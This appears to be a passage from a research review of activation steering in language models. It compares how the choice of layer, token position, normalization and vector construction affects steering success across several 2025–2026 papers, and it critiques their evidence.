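Without steering, the Qwen model averaged 14.3% on six math benchmarks. A single steering vector at any layer from 0 to 22 raised this to between 35.1% and 40.1%, with the best result at layer 16. A vector at layer 27, the last layer, raised it to only 29.4%. The Llama model averaged 11.7% without steering, between 20.1% and 24.7% with a vector at any layer but the last, and 14.7% with a vector at the last layer.

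Adding the right vector at an early layer can therefore have a useful effect. This suggests that vectors from contrasting examples fail there mainly because the activations don't yet contain a good direction. However, math and emotional tone are different enough that the comparison is only indirect.

The weak result at the last layer fits the second part of the explanation. In Qwen, the last-layer vector mostly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". When Sinii and colleagues added "To" to the end of each prompt, without steering, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

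Wang and colleagues give a more specific account of where steering stops working well. They used the logit lens, which converts the activation at each layer directly into word scores. The word for the target emotion typically entered the top 50 at layer 23, four layers after the steering peak, which they place at layer 19 in this analysis. They conclude that steering works best after the concept has formed but before the output word is fixed. The order of the layers is consistent with this explanation, but the evidence comes from one model, and they didn't test whether changing the layer at which the word is fixed also changes the best layer for steering.

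### The best layer for probing and the best layer for steering

Researchers often steer at the layer where a probe is most accurate. Wang and colleagues tested this practice in three models that take text, audio and images. The table gives the best layers, with depth in parentheses, and the correlation across layers between probe accuracy and steering effect.

| Model | Layers | Best for probing | Best for steering | Correlation |
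|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | 0.36 |

The best layer for probing varies from 0.29 to 1.00 of the model's depth, while the best layer for steering varies only from 0.48 to 0.74. Wang and colleagues conclude that it is a mistake to choose a steering layer by probe accuracy, and recommend steering at a depth of about 0.5 to 0.75 instead.

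The peaks do differ in their data, but probe accuracy is more useful for choosing a steering layer than this conclusion suggests. Before extending the test to the other two models, they decided to count either a correlation below 0.30 between probe accuracy and steering effect or peaks at least five layers apart as a separation. All three models had peaks at least five layers apart, but their correlations were all at least 0.30, so layers with better probes tended to steer better. In Qwen, the probe had already reached 95% of its maximum accuracy at layer 20, so a rule like the Earliest Informative Layer would have selected the best steering layer or one near it.

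They also report that steering in the middle layers was about 26 times stronger than at the best probing layer. However, the middle-layer result came from adding vectors at four layers at once, which raised the probability of joy by 0.549, while the other came from a single vector at layer 27, which raised it by 0.021. A random vector of the same length at layer 27 raised it by 0.019. A single vector at layer 18 raised it by 0.152, about seven times the effect at layer 27, but with only 30 prompts the confidence interval ran from −0.004 to 0.313. Neither ratio means much, because the layer 27 effect is so close to zero.

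### The two-factor model and MiniCPM

Wang and colleagues turned the two-part explanation into a formula for the steering effect at layer L:

steer(L) ∝ max(0, probe(L) − θ) × max(0, L_max − L − τ)

The first factor is how far probe accuracy exceeds a threshold θ. The second is the number of layers left after L, minus a minimum τ. If either factor is zero, the formula predicts no effect. For Qwen, θ was set to 0.54 and τ to 0, and the last layer is 27. If the probe's accuracy were 0.60 at layer 14, 0.72 at layer 20 and 0.75 at layer 26, the products would be 0.06 × 13 = 0.78, 0.18 × 7 = 1.26 and 0.21 × 1 = 0.21. Layer 20 would be best because layer 26, despite its more accurate probe, has only one layer after it.

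They fitted θ and τ separately for each model. The formula then matched the peak layer exactly in Qwen and missed it by one layer in Phi-4. This is weak support for the formula, because they adjusted two numbers per model to match a single peak. The fitted values also differ widely, with τ at 0 for Qwen and 14 for Phi-4, so they would not help predict the peak in a new model.

In MiniCPM, the formula's peak was at layer 10, the best probing layer, but steering worked best at layer 19. No choice of θ and τ could have fixed this, because past the best probing layer the first factor can't exceed its value at that layer and the second keeps shrinking. The product therefore always peaks at or before the best probing layer.

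Wang and colleagues suggest that some models have a third requirement, a minimum depth below which steering doesn't work. MiniCPM's steering peak could instead be mostly noise. When they added joy vectors at four layers of that model, including layer 18, the probability of joy rose by 0.022, with a confidence interval that included zero. If steering barely works in MiniCPM, we can learn little from its best layer, and the evidence for a shared band of depths is limited to two models whose best layers are at 0.48 and 0.74.

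### A test in speech recognition

*A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis, 2026) compared probing and steering in three 24-layer speech recognition models, which make more errors for some groups of speakers than for others. Bourrel and colleagues shifted the activations of a group with more errors toward those of a group with fewer, hoping to reduce the errors. They ranked the layers by probe accuracy and by how much steering helped, and calculated the rank correlation ρ between the two rankings, which is 1 if they match and 0 if they are unrelated.

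Probe accuracy was a good guide to which layer to steer for age in HuBERT, where ρ was 0.64 and the best layers were 13 for probing and 12 for steering. It was useless for speaker sex in Whisper, where ρ was 0.004 and the best layers were 9 for probing and 23 for steering.

The zero correlation is hard to interpret because steering had so little effect. In the 22 settings that Bourrel and colleagues selected for a rerun, the error rate never fell by as much as 0.7 percentage points. In Whisper, the gap between men and women was only 0.76 points. When layers differ this little, chance can determine how they rank, which alone would push the correlation toward zero.

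### Edits that fade

A steering vector can clearly affect the next layer without changing the output. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, had Llama 3.1 8B read short stories and rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad or frightening they were. Adding a probe's weights as a steering vector at a single layer, around layer 8, didn't change the ratings. Probes on later layers showed that the predicted happiness rose where they had added the vector, then fell back within a few layers. When they added vectors at every layer from 7 to 14, the effect lasted to the output. Difference-of-means vectors, unlike probe weights, were effective when added at a single layer.

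Bigelow and colleagues conclude that the later layers corrected the edit. That may be right, but their experiment does not rule out two other explanations. Adding vectors at eight layers makes a larger total change than adding a vector at one, so a fair comparison would include a single vector of eight times the strength. A probe on a later layer also has its own weights, so it may not detect a change that is still there but now points in a different direction.

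Sinii and colleagues show that such changes of direction happen even when steering works. They measured how each of their trained vectors changed the activations in later layers. One layer later, the change pointed in nearly the same direction for every token. It then drifted and was soon almost at right angles to the vectors they had trained for those later layers. Yet vectors added in the lowest layers produced most of the gain in math scores. To show that later layers cancel an edit, a researcher would have to track the added vector itself as well as the readings of later probes.

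Bourrel and colleagues steered men's recordings toward women's at layer 4 of the speech model Wav2Vec2, and the share that the next layer's probe classified as female rose from 8% to nearly 100%. The effect was gone by the last layer, where the share was about 40% with or without steering, and the model made slightly more errors than it did without steering. In Whisper, another speech model, a similar shift lasted. The final layer's probe classified 97% of the steered recordings as the target sex, compared with 5% of the unsteered ones, but the error rate fell by only 0.24 points. An edit can therefore last to the final layer and still do little to reduce errors, because the direction that separates the groups isn't what causes the errors.

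*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports steering Llama 3.3 70B at layer 33 instead of layer 50 because the results were clearer. The paper hypothesizes that an earlier edit leaves more layers to process and possibly correct it. If later layers do correct edits, that is a drawback of steering earlier. The paper also acknowledges that choosing the layer by its results could bias the findings.

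### Edits that a normalization step blocks

In the math experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Sinii and colleagues' vectors reached only 20.9% at layer 23 and 21.1% at layer 24, compared with 35.5% at layer 22 and 38.2% at layer 25. The team trained a separate vector for each layer, so a poorly extracted direction can't explain the drop.

To find the obstacle, Sinii and colleagues trained new vectors at several points between layers 24 and 25. A vector added just after the normalization at the start of layer 25 did about as well as one added at the end of that layer, so they concluded that the normalization had been limiting the vector. Normalization rescales the activation and multiplies each of its numbers by a learned weight, so it could shrink a vector that is short compared with the activation, or one that lies mostly in numbers with small weights. They did not establish which of these was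 the cause. It is also unclear why vectors from layer 22 still work, since they pass through the same normalization.

A researcher who had tried only layer 24 might have concluded that steering hardly helps this model. Testing only every fourth or fifth layer carries a similar risk, because the skipped layers may behave differently from their neighbors.

### One layer or several

When an edit at one layer fades or gets stuck, an obvious remedy is to add vectors at several layers. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes steering a block of five neighboring layers because the effect was spread across them.

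Steering at more layers also increases the total steering strength. In Wang and colleagues' test on joy, moving a single vector from layer 27 to layer 18 raised the effect from 0.02 to 0.15, and steering at four layers raised it to 0.55. They attribute most of the overall gap to layer position, but in absolute terms the extra layers added about three times as much to the effect as the move did. Each of the four vectors was as strong as the single one, so the test doesn't show whether dividing the same total strength among several layers works better than applying it all at one.

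Whether the trained math vectors work better at all layers or at a single layer depends on how the model picks its words. When Qwen sampled words at random according to their probabilities, vectors at all layers scored 42.9% and the best single layer scored 40.1%. When it always took the most likely word, all layers scored 42.6% and the best single layer scored 43.9%. Sinii and colleagues suggest that one vector can find the right mechanism but can't make the model confident enough to withstand random sampling.

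Steering at more layers can also make results worse. In *TOPOSTEER*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) steered five models toward personality traits at one, two or three layers, always with a strength of 1 per layer. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the average probability of the target answer was 66.7% without steering. With layers chosen by LayerNavigator, an existing method, it rose to 73.8% at one layer and 81.4% at two, then fell to 75.1% at three.

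One possible reason is that the vectors all come from the unsteered model, but the first edit changes the activations to which the next is applied. Nguyen and colleagues added the vectors one at a time and recomputed the remaining ones after each step. For layers chosen by their main method, this lowered the result in eight of ten comparisons, usually by less than a point, so outdated vectors were probably not the main problem.

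### Choosing a layer by how well the examples separate

Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, tried to replace most of the sweep with a number they could compute from the training activations. They used the discriminability index d′, which other researchers had introduced to predict which behaviors can be steered at all. To calculate it, they project every training activation onto the difference of means, which gives one number per example, and then compare the two groups:

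d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(var₊ + var₋))

In the toy example from the start, the positives scored 8 and 14 along the difference of means and the negatives 2 and 0. The means are 11 and 1, and the variances are 9 and 1, so d′ = 10/√5, or about 4.5. A layer with the same means but more scatter within each group would have a lower d′. Computing d′ uses the same activations as computing the steering vector, so ranking all the layers requires no further runs of the model.

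They tested five behaviors in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B. The full sweep covered layers 10 to 31 at five strengths, which took 110 runs per behavior. Steering only at the layer with the highest d′ took 5 runs, and trying the three layers with the highest d′ took 15. They used validation examples to choose the strength and to pick among the three layers. They then calculated how much of the gain from the best layer in the full sweep each smaller search recovered. On multiple-choice questions about hallucination, for example, Llama showed the behavior 36% of the time without steering, 48% at the layer with the highest d′, 66% at the best of the top three and 80% at the best layer in the full sweep. The layer with the highest d′ therefore recovered 12 of 44 points, or 27%, and the top three recovered 68%.

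The table gives the median recovery across models and behaviors. For open-ended text, Hundia and colleagues built the vectors from three sets of tokens and used a judge model to score the replies.

| Test | Activations used for the vector | Top layer | Top three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Open-ended | mean over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Open-ended | last token of the prompt | 80% | 99% |
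| Open-ended | last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

Some misses were much larger than the medians. On multiple-choice questions, hallucination was the weakest behavior overall although its d′ was among the highest, so a high d′ doesn't guarantee that the layers are ranked correctly. In open-ended text, even with vectors averaged over the response, Llama's score for survival instinct (on a scale from 0 to 1) reached 0.50 with the top three layers and 0.76 with the best one. Vectors from the last response token were the least reliable. In Qwen, the top three layers raised corrigibility from 0.44 to 0.60, while the best layer raised it to 0.93.

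The tests used only 50 multiple-choice questions or 32 open-ended prompts per behavior, so individual results are uncertain. More seriously, Hundia and colleagues compared d′ only with the full sweep. If many middle layers steer about equally well, always picking the same middle layer might also recover most of the gain.

### TopoSteer and its objection to separability

Nguyen and colleagues argue that separability scores like d′ measure the wrong thing. A steering vector made from pairs is the average of the differences within the pairs, but a separability score depends only on how far apart the two groups are and how much each one scatters. LayerNavigator also measures how closely the differences agree in direction, but not how much they vary in length.

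Their method, TopoSteer, scores each layer in four steps:

1. Rescale each number in the activations to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over all the examples.
2. In every pair, subtract the negative example's activation from the positive one's. Nguyen and colleagues call the result a displacement.
3. Treat the displacements as a cloud of points and join them all with the shortest possible network of straight links.
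4. Add up the lengths of the links. The total is the layer's score.

The researcher then steers at the highest-scoring layers with ordinary difference-of-means vectors. Suppose that, after rescaling, three pairs have displacements of (2,0), (2,3) and (5,0). Their average is (3,1), and the shortest network connecting them has two links of length 3, so the score is 6. If the displacements were half as far from their average, the steering vector would still be (3,1), but the score would be 3. TopoSteer thus gives a higher score to the layer where the displacements vary more. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, with the group means and the rescaling held fixed, greater variation between examples always raises their score and lowers the separability score.

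This proof shows that the two scores can rank layers in opposite orders, but not which order is better for steering. A single average represents the pairs best when they agree, so one might expect steering to work better at layers where they agree, which is the opposite of what TopoSteer assumes. Support for the method therefore has to come from its results.

Nguyen and colleagues tested it on six personality traits, using questions that the model answers Yes or No. The table shows the probability of the target answer, averaged over their five models. Without steering, this average was 75.3%.

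| How the layers were chosen | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability alone | 76.5% | 77.9% | 77.0% |
| At random | 76.6% | 78.0% | 77.8% |
| LayerNavigator | 77.7% | 79.9% | 78.9% |
| TopoSteer | 78.0% | 79.3% | 79.4% |
| TopoSteer, displacements scaled to length 1 | 79.2% | 83.1% | 82.2% |

They report that TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 comparisons, tied in one and lost in four. Those figures match the version with displacements scaled to length 1. The main version won seven, tied one and lost seven. This is awkward for their argument, because the more successful version discards the lengths that they criticize LayerNavigator for ignoring. Most of that version's advantage comes from one model, Qwen2.5 3B. Across the other four models, it averaged less than one point above LayerNavigator.

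Separability did no better than choosing layers at random, which seems to contradict Hundia and colleagues' results, because the separability score equals d′²/(d′² + 4) and so ranks layers exactly as d′ does on the same activations. Differences in set-up could explain this. Nguyen and colleagues rescale the activations before scoring them and use a strength of 1 at every layer, while Hundia and colleagues try strengths up to 10 and keep the best one for each layer. A fixed strength can make a good layer look ineffective, as Panickssery and colleagues acknowledged about their own sweep.

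TopoSteer's largest gain also needs a test on open-ended text. For conscientiousness in Qwen2.5 3B, the length-1 version selected layers 33 to 35, the last three in the model, and reached 84.9%, compared with 51.6% for LayerNavigator's layers 21 to 23. In Wang and colleagues' free-text sweep, the last three layers had almost no effect. A vector near the output can make Yes or No more likely on every question. This would raise the average if the unsteered model was too biased toward one answer, but it wouldn't necessarily make the model write more conscientiously.

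Testing layers is also quick on short questions. Nguyen and colleagues compared TopoSteer with a method that tests candidate layers on labeled prompts and learns to choose several for each input. That method averaged 81.3%, compared with 78.9% for TopoSteer, and took 16 minutes for all six traits instead of 8. Avoiding a sweep saves much more time on open-ended text, where every run requires full replies and a judge model. Of these two shortcuts, only d′ has been tried on such text.

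## Steering experiments that vary the token positions

Changing only the tokens from which a researcher reads a steering vector can more than double how often steering succeeds. The choice of which tokens receive the vector can by itself change the maximum usable steering strength by a factor of ten or more.

### Six sources for the same vector

Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, added the steering vector the same way throughout and varied the text and tokens they read it from. They used three open models (Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) and 20 targets in four families. Eleven targets were things for the model to mention, such as dogs or coffee, and seven were moods or styles, such as anger or heavy emoji use. The other two were refusing every question and giving nonsensical answers.

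They built each vector from 16 texts, using up to five methods, and added it only while the model wrote its answer. The questions were unrelated to the target (for example, "What supports creativity?"). A judge model counted an answer as a success only if it showed the target and was still readable, so an answer that just repeated "cat" failed.

Ye and colleagues took activations from a prompt asking for the behavior, the same prompt followed by an answer that showed it, or the answer alone. They used either the last token's activation or the average over all tokens in the text. The table gives the success rates, averaged over construction methods with each family weighted equally.

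| Source text | Tokens read | Llama | Qwen | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | last | 0.336 | 0.506 | 0.586 | 0.476 |
| Prompt | average | 0.164 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | last | 0.060 | 0.210 | 0.473 | 0.248 |
| Prompt and answer | average | 0.231 | 0.527 | 0.521 | 0.426 |
| Answer | last | 0.078 | 0.241 | 0.330 | 0.216 |
| Answer | average | 0.119 | 0.193 | 0.281 | 0.198 |

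Every score in the table is the best from a grid of four layers for reading, four for adding and a range of strengths, so a researcher who fixed the settings in advance would probably get lower scores. To check the main contrast, Ye and colleagues chose the settings on validation questions and scored them on different ones. The last prompt token still beat the average over the answer by 0.20 in Llama, 0.29 in Qwen and 0.28 in Gemma. They don't report this check for the runner-up, the average over prompt and answer.

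The size of the gap also depends on the judge. When a second judge model, Gemma 3 27B, rescored the same outputs, average success was 0.84 for the last prompt token and 0.63 for the averaged answer, a ratio of 1.3, compared with 2.4 under the original judge.

### Different targets favor different tokens

The averages hide large differences between targets. Ye and colleagues give a full breakdown for Gemma, and these are its figures for the difference of means:

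| Source text | Tokens read | Mood or style | Thing to mention | Nonsense | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | last | 0.934 | 0.709 | 0.886 | 0.537 |
| Prompt | average | 0.954 | 0.611 | 0.957 | 0.050 |
| Prompt and answer | last | 0.690 | 0.847 | 0.971 | 0.037 |
| Prompt and answer | average | 0.969 | 0.742 | 0.957 | 0.475 |
| Answer | last | 0.789 | 0.314 | 0.257 | 0.625 |
| Answer | average | 0.670 | 0.185 | 0.014 | 0.425 |

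The last prompt token doesn't score highest in any column. Its average is high because it does reasonably well in all of them, while some other positions fail almost completely on refusal. Refusal alone counts for a quarter of the overall score, as much as all eleven things to mention combined.

With the difference of means, averaging over prompt and answer scores slightly higher overall in Gemma than using the last prompt token, at 0.786 to 0.767. For Gemma, the last prompt token's lead in the first table comes from two other construction methods. One finds the main direction of variation in the positive examples without using negative ones, and the other picks features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits activations into more interpretable parts. So a researcher using the difference of means has strong evidence against reading the answer alone, but no strong evidence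 for preferring the last prompt token to an average over prompt and answer.

### Just before the behavior or just after it

Ye and colleagues explain their results by whether activations are read before or after the model produces the behavior. Activations read just before it, which they call execution-boundary states, reflect what the model is about to do, while those read afterwards, called post-realization states, reflect what the text already contains. They argue that steering needs information about what the model is about to do. On this view, a probe might easily detect dogs in a finished sentence about dogs, but the activations there would work poorly for steering the model to mention dogs elsewhere.

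They tested this with prompts that stop just before the target word. In the dog example, the prompt tells the model to answer with a short sentence about dogs, then asks what helps it feel less stressed. The answer begins "During the week, I feel less stressed with my" and stops. They read the activation at "my", where the next word should be "dog". One version of the prompt had only the instruction, another had only three complete examples of answers about dogs, and a third had both.

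Prompts with both the instruction and the examples had the highest average success, 0.551, compared with 0.483 for the instruction alone and 0.214 for the examples alone. The examples-only result fits the explanation poorly, because those prompts also stop right before the target but steer hardly better than an averaged answer. Ye and colleagues suggest that examples alone may not reliably prepare the model to produce the target. But the instruction-only version also scored just 0.007 higher than the first table's ordinary prompt, which ends before the answer starts. Much of the benefit may therefore come from including an explicit instruction, which answer-only texts lack, regardless of the exact token position read.

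For things to mention, the last token after a finished answer was the best source in Gemma with all five construction methods. This is also hard to explain if the state at that token only recorded what the model had already said, because it should then have been a weak source. Perhaps the state also reflects the instruction, which is still in the prompt and would apply to the next answer too.

Ye and colleagues also used 16 tasks in which a short answer completes the behavior, such as giving the antonym of "big". Once the model has written "small", it has no answer left to prepare. Vectors read just before the answer steered far better than vectors averaged over the finished pair, such as "big" and "small". However, the finished pair came without an instruction or examples, while the other texts had one or both. A fairer test would keep the whole prompt, add the answer and read the vector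 at the answer's token.

In their last test, they removed from the prompt-and-answer vectors the component along a vector read before the behavior. Success fell from 0.52 to 0.31 in Gemma, from 0.53 to 0.33 in Qwen and from 0.23 to 0.15 in Llama. The drop shows that the two vectors share something useful, but we would expect that of any two vectors that steer toward the same target, so the result is weak evidence about timing.

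### Tail subtraction

An activation read at "my" also reflects the question, the half-written sentence and the chat format. To remove these, Ye and colleagues ran the last question and the half-written answer again without the instruction or examples. They call this shorter text the tail. They then subtracted one activation from the other at the same final token:

s = h(full prompt) − h(tail only)

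Suppose the activation at "my" is (6,5) in the full prompt and (2,5) in the tail. The difference, (4,0), is what the instruction and examples added, since the 5 common to both cancels. The steering vector is the average of these differences over all the source prompts.

The table compares this with averaging only the positive activations and with subtracting the activations of ordinary negative prompts, which have their own neutral instructions, examples and half-written answers.

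| Construction | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive prompts only | 0.288 | 0.168 | 0.406 |
| Minus negative prompts | 0.601 | 0.348 | 0.584 |
| Minus the tail | 0.863 | 0.546 | 0.725 |

Tail subtraction again came first in all three models, but by smaller margins, when the main direction of variation replaced the mean. It raised success by 0.09 in Gemma and 0.12 in the other two models, compared with ordinary negative prompts.

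The gains are large, and the method takes only one extra short run per source prompt. The reason for the gains is less certain. Ye and colleagues found that the full and tail activations pointed in more similar directions in Gemma and Qwen than in Llama, and they write that Gemma and Qwen gained most. Their figures don't support the claim about gains, since with means, Llama gained 0.20 over negative prompts and Qwen only 0.14.

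A simpler explanation is that the texts in each pair are better matched. As in CAA, subtracting their activations cancels whatever the two texts share, but here they share their final words instead of their beginning. Subtracting the activations of equally well-matched texts at other token positions could show how much the reading position adds.

### The disagreement over persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues, in *Persona Vectors* (2025), read character traits from the model's responses. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes their method as taking the difference in mean activation across all response tokens. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion about the effect of source text differs from that of Chen and colleagues, who studied it for a small set of traits.

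None of the six sources in the first table reproduces this recipe. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses a closely related one, which averages activations over the response tokens only, with the system prompt and the user's question in context. Ye and colleagues' answer-only condition omits the prompt, while their prompt-and-answer condition includes it but also averages over the prompt tokens. A poor result for answers without a prompt is therefore weak evidence against averaging over responses that follow one.

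The responses differ too. *Anatomy of Post-Training* samples 2,400 responses per trait from the model itself and then filters them, while Ye and colleagues build each vector from 16 texts, with answers taken from prepared files. When a model generates its own angry reply, it is about to continue the anger at nearly every token. An average over those tokens would therefore include plenty of the preparation that Ye and colleagues consider useful, a point they make when explaining why answers sometimes work.

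Differences between the targets may explain much of the remaining variation. For moods and styles in Gemma, the tested targets closest to character traits, the average over the prompt and answer beat the last prompt token with four of the five construction methods. For refusal, the last prompt token did much better than an average over the prompt, probably because the start of the model's reply determines whether it refuses.

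Search procedures can also favor one position, because a fixed coefficient gives an advantage to whichever tokens yield the longer vector. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering*, which adapts Chen and colleagues' recipe to eight harmful traits, tried different layers at a fixed coefficient of 2 and kept the layer with the strongest trait among those with acceptable coherence. Ye and colleagues instead searched over strengths separately for every source.

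Testing both traits and refusal in the same models could resolve the disagreement. The experiment would compare vectors taken from the last prompt token with vectors averaged over response tokens, keeping the prompt in context for both. It would scale the vectors to the same length and choose layers and strengths on validation questions. If the difference in targets explains the disagreement, averaging should work better than the last prompt token for traits and worse for refusal. If the missing prompt explains it, averaging should work well for both.

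Steering results can depend on the kind of text used for testing as well as the kind used to build the vectors. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) built persona vectors from descriptions, dialogues and narration in the 8-billion-parameter model Apertus. Vectors for the same persona built from different kinds of text had cosine similarities below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same direction. On each kind of test prompt, the vector built from the matching kind of text had the strongest average effect. Results varied so much between prompts that this ranking is uncertain, but a comparison tested only on dialogue could easily favor vectors built from dialogue.

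Some properties seem to suit averaging. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that language vectors work better when averaged over tokens than when taken from the last token. Every word of a French text is evidence that it is French, while the last token may be a full stop.

### What counts as the last token

A chat model's template adds tokens that mark where each message begins and ends and who is speaking. The last token before the reply is therefore usually one of these markers, not the user's last word. The activations at the markers after the message can reflect the whole request. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) points out that the number of these tokens differs between models, which can change the best position to read from.

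Moving the reading position by a token or two can greatly change how well steering works. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) compares reading positions across 512 concepts. For moods, steering succeeded about 73% of the time with vectors read at the marker that opens the speaker's label, and 99% of the time with vectors read at the marker that closes it. In Llama 3's template, which uses markers of this kind, only the speaker's name separates the two. The paper proposes using the model's attention to choose the token instead of fixing it in advance.

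Counting tokens from the end can also select the wrong token. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), reading at a fixed index often captured padding, which fills short texts up to a common length, or the marker that ends the text. The researchers instead located the parenthesis that closes the multiple-choice answer, separately for each model. Two papers that report reading "the last token" may therefore have read different kinds of token, such as a word, a punctuation mark or a template marker.

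Template markers before the user's message normally carry no information about it, because most language models write from left to right. Masked diffusion models instead fill in missing words throughout a text, so a token can reflect what follows it. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) therefore reads activations at the markers on both sides of the message, which keep the same place in the template however long the message is.

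### Strength depends on the tokens edited

Ye and colleagues varied the tokens at which they read the vector but used one rule for adding it. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) read every vector at the last prompt token and varied where they added it, using four different sets of tokens. To find a comparable range of strengths for each set, they looked for the smallest factor at which most outputs became incoherent.

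| Tokens edited | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt and output tokens | 3 | 3 |

These values are breaking points, not recommended settings. A factor of 5 is already too much for Llama when the vector is added to every prompt token, but it is a sixteenth of the limit when the vector is added to the last token alone. Readers can therefore tell very little about how strongly a paper steered the model from a reported strength of 5 unless they also know which tokens it applies to.

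Multiplying the factor by the number of tokens doesn't solve the problem, because the totals at the breaking points still differ widely. In a 20-token prompt, a breaking point of 5 at every token adds up to 100. In Gemma, a breaking point of 50 at every token of a 32-token reply, the longest that Gao and colleagues allowed, adds up to 1,600. One possible reason is that editing all the prompt tokens distorts the question, while editing only the last prompt token or only the output leaves nearly all of the prompt intact for the model to refer back to.

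The figures are rough because Gao and colleagues chose them by inspection and report only one per model, covering all their concepts. The factors multiply vectors of different lengths, so Llama's higher limits don't show that it tolerates proportionally stronger steering than Gemma.

The best tokens to edit can also vary by input. In *Language Steering*, adding the vector to the worked examples in the prompt gave Llama 3.1 8B its highest average accuracy on math problems, but other positions were better for some languages.

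### Why editing one token can be enough

Panickssery and colleagues suggested that a larger vector might work if it were applied to fewer tokens. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) gives a reason to expect this. An instruction in a prompt appears only once, yet it affects the whole reply because later tokens keep attending to it. An edited token also stays in the context, where later tokens can attend to it.

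They start with a single attention head. The head gives each available token j a weight a_j and averages what the tokens contribute, v_j:

o = Σ a_j v_j / Σ a_j

Suppose the last prompt token has a weight of 2 and a value of 1, and an extra instruction token would have a weight of 1 and a value of 4. Together, they would add 2 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 6 to the top of the fraction and 3 to the bottom. A single token with a weight of 3 and a value of 2 would add the same amounts. Zhu and Zhu prove that some vector turns the existing token into such a replacement if there is a direction that changes its weight without changing its value.

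The proof covers one head at one layer and holds the other activations fixed. With several heads, an exact match may not exist, and the required vector depends on the prompt. In OLMo 3 7B, an open model, vectors fitted to imitate a safety instruction pointed partly in the same direction as the difference of means. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that a difference-of-means vector works like an instruction.

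Zhu and Zhu also derive how much stronger an edit must be if it moves from a set of tokens S to a single token j in that set. If λ is the original strength, the matching strength is

β = λ × (Σ a_i over S) / a_j

For example, suppose five tokens have attention weights of 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1, which add up to 10, and each is edited at a strength of 0.1. Putting the whole edit on the first token requires a strength of 0.1 × 10/4 = 0.25, and putting it on the last requires 1. The formula is exact only if the edits leave the attention weights unchanged. When Zhu and Zhu replaced 128 weak edits with a single strong one in OLMo 3 7B, the predicted strength gave the closest match of those they tried, but they matched only the attention output. The formula also doesn't cover how repeated edits change the text that the model writes.

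Their main experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. The tasks were refusing harmful requests, writing positively, writing politely, and ending a math solution with the answer either in a box or in plain text. They added the vector at the last prompt token, at five tokens starting there, or at every token from there to the end of the reply. Using 50 tuning examples that were separate from the final test examples, they chose the layer and strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's accuracy on general questions or math.

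Editing one or five tokens often kept much of the control of full steering and preserved more accuracy, though full steering gave stronger control in some cases. A written instruction did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering was better at producing refusals and plain-text answers.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to full steering. For simple addition, Zhu and Zhu tried only the relative strengths 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. If 0.1 is too weak for full steering and 1 damages the text, they would have missed the best value, which lies in between. An edit to one token probably works over a wider range of strengths, so testing such widely spaced values would affect it less.

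It is also unclear how the effect lasts. In one example, the edit at the last prompt token leads the model to begin with "Sorry", and that word may then be the main cause of the rest of the refusal. Sinii and colleagues saw something similar with their last-layer vector in Llama, which mainly made "Step" more likely as the first word. When the model always took the most likely next word, supplying "Step" without steering worked better than the vector. They suggest that the vector also disturbed later words.

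The first word is a less convincing explanation of the effect in math solutions, where the requested format appears only after long reasoning. Zhu and Zhu leave open whether the effect persists through the edited activation or through the text written after it. Researchers could test this by keeping the edit but replacing the start of the reply with text from an unsteered run.

### Vectors trained for a few prompt tokens

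In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained vectors specifically for editing prompt tokens. They wanted to bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to unrelated requests. They adjusted the direction and strength together until the model produced the desired responses, so they did not have to search for a strength afterwards.

The table shows their comparison of token positions on ten concepts per model. The first number is an overall score from 0 to 2, which combines how well the answer includes the concept, how well it follows the request and how fluent it is. The number in parentheses is the score for including the concept.

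| Tokens edited | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt and reply | 0.65 (0.97) | 0.86 (1.17) | 0.93 (1.27) |
| Whole prompt | 0.54 (1.12) | 0.71 (1.41) | 0.88 (1.58) |
| First four of the prompt | 0.59 (0.63) | 0.73 (0.85) | 0.94 (0.97) |
| Last four of the prompt | 0.69 (0.83) | 0.77 (1.03) | 1.08 (1.24) |
| First two and last two | 0.70 (0.82) | 0.92 (1.14) | 1.16 (1.33) |
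| First four and last four | 0.69 (0.85) | 0.89 (1.09) | 1.13 (1.30) |

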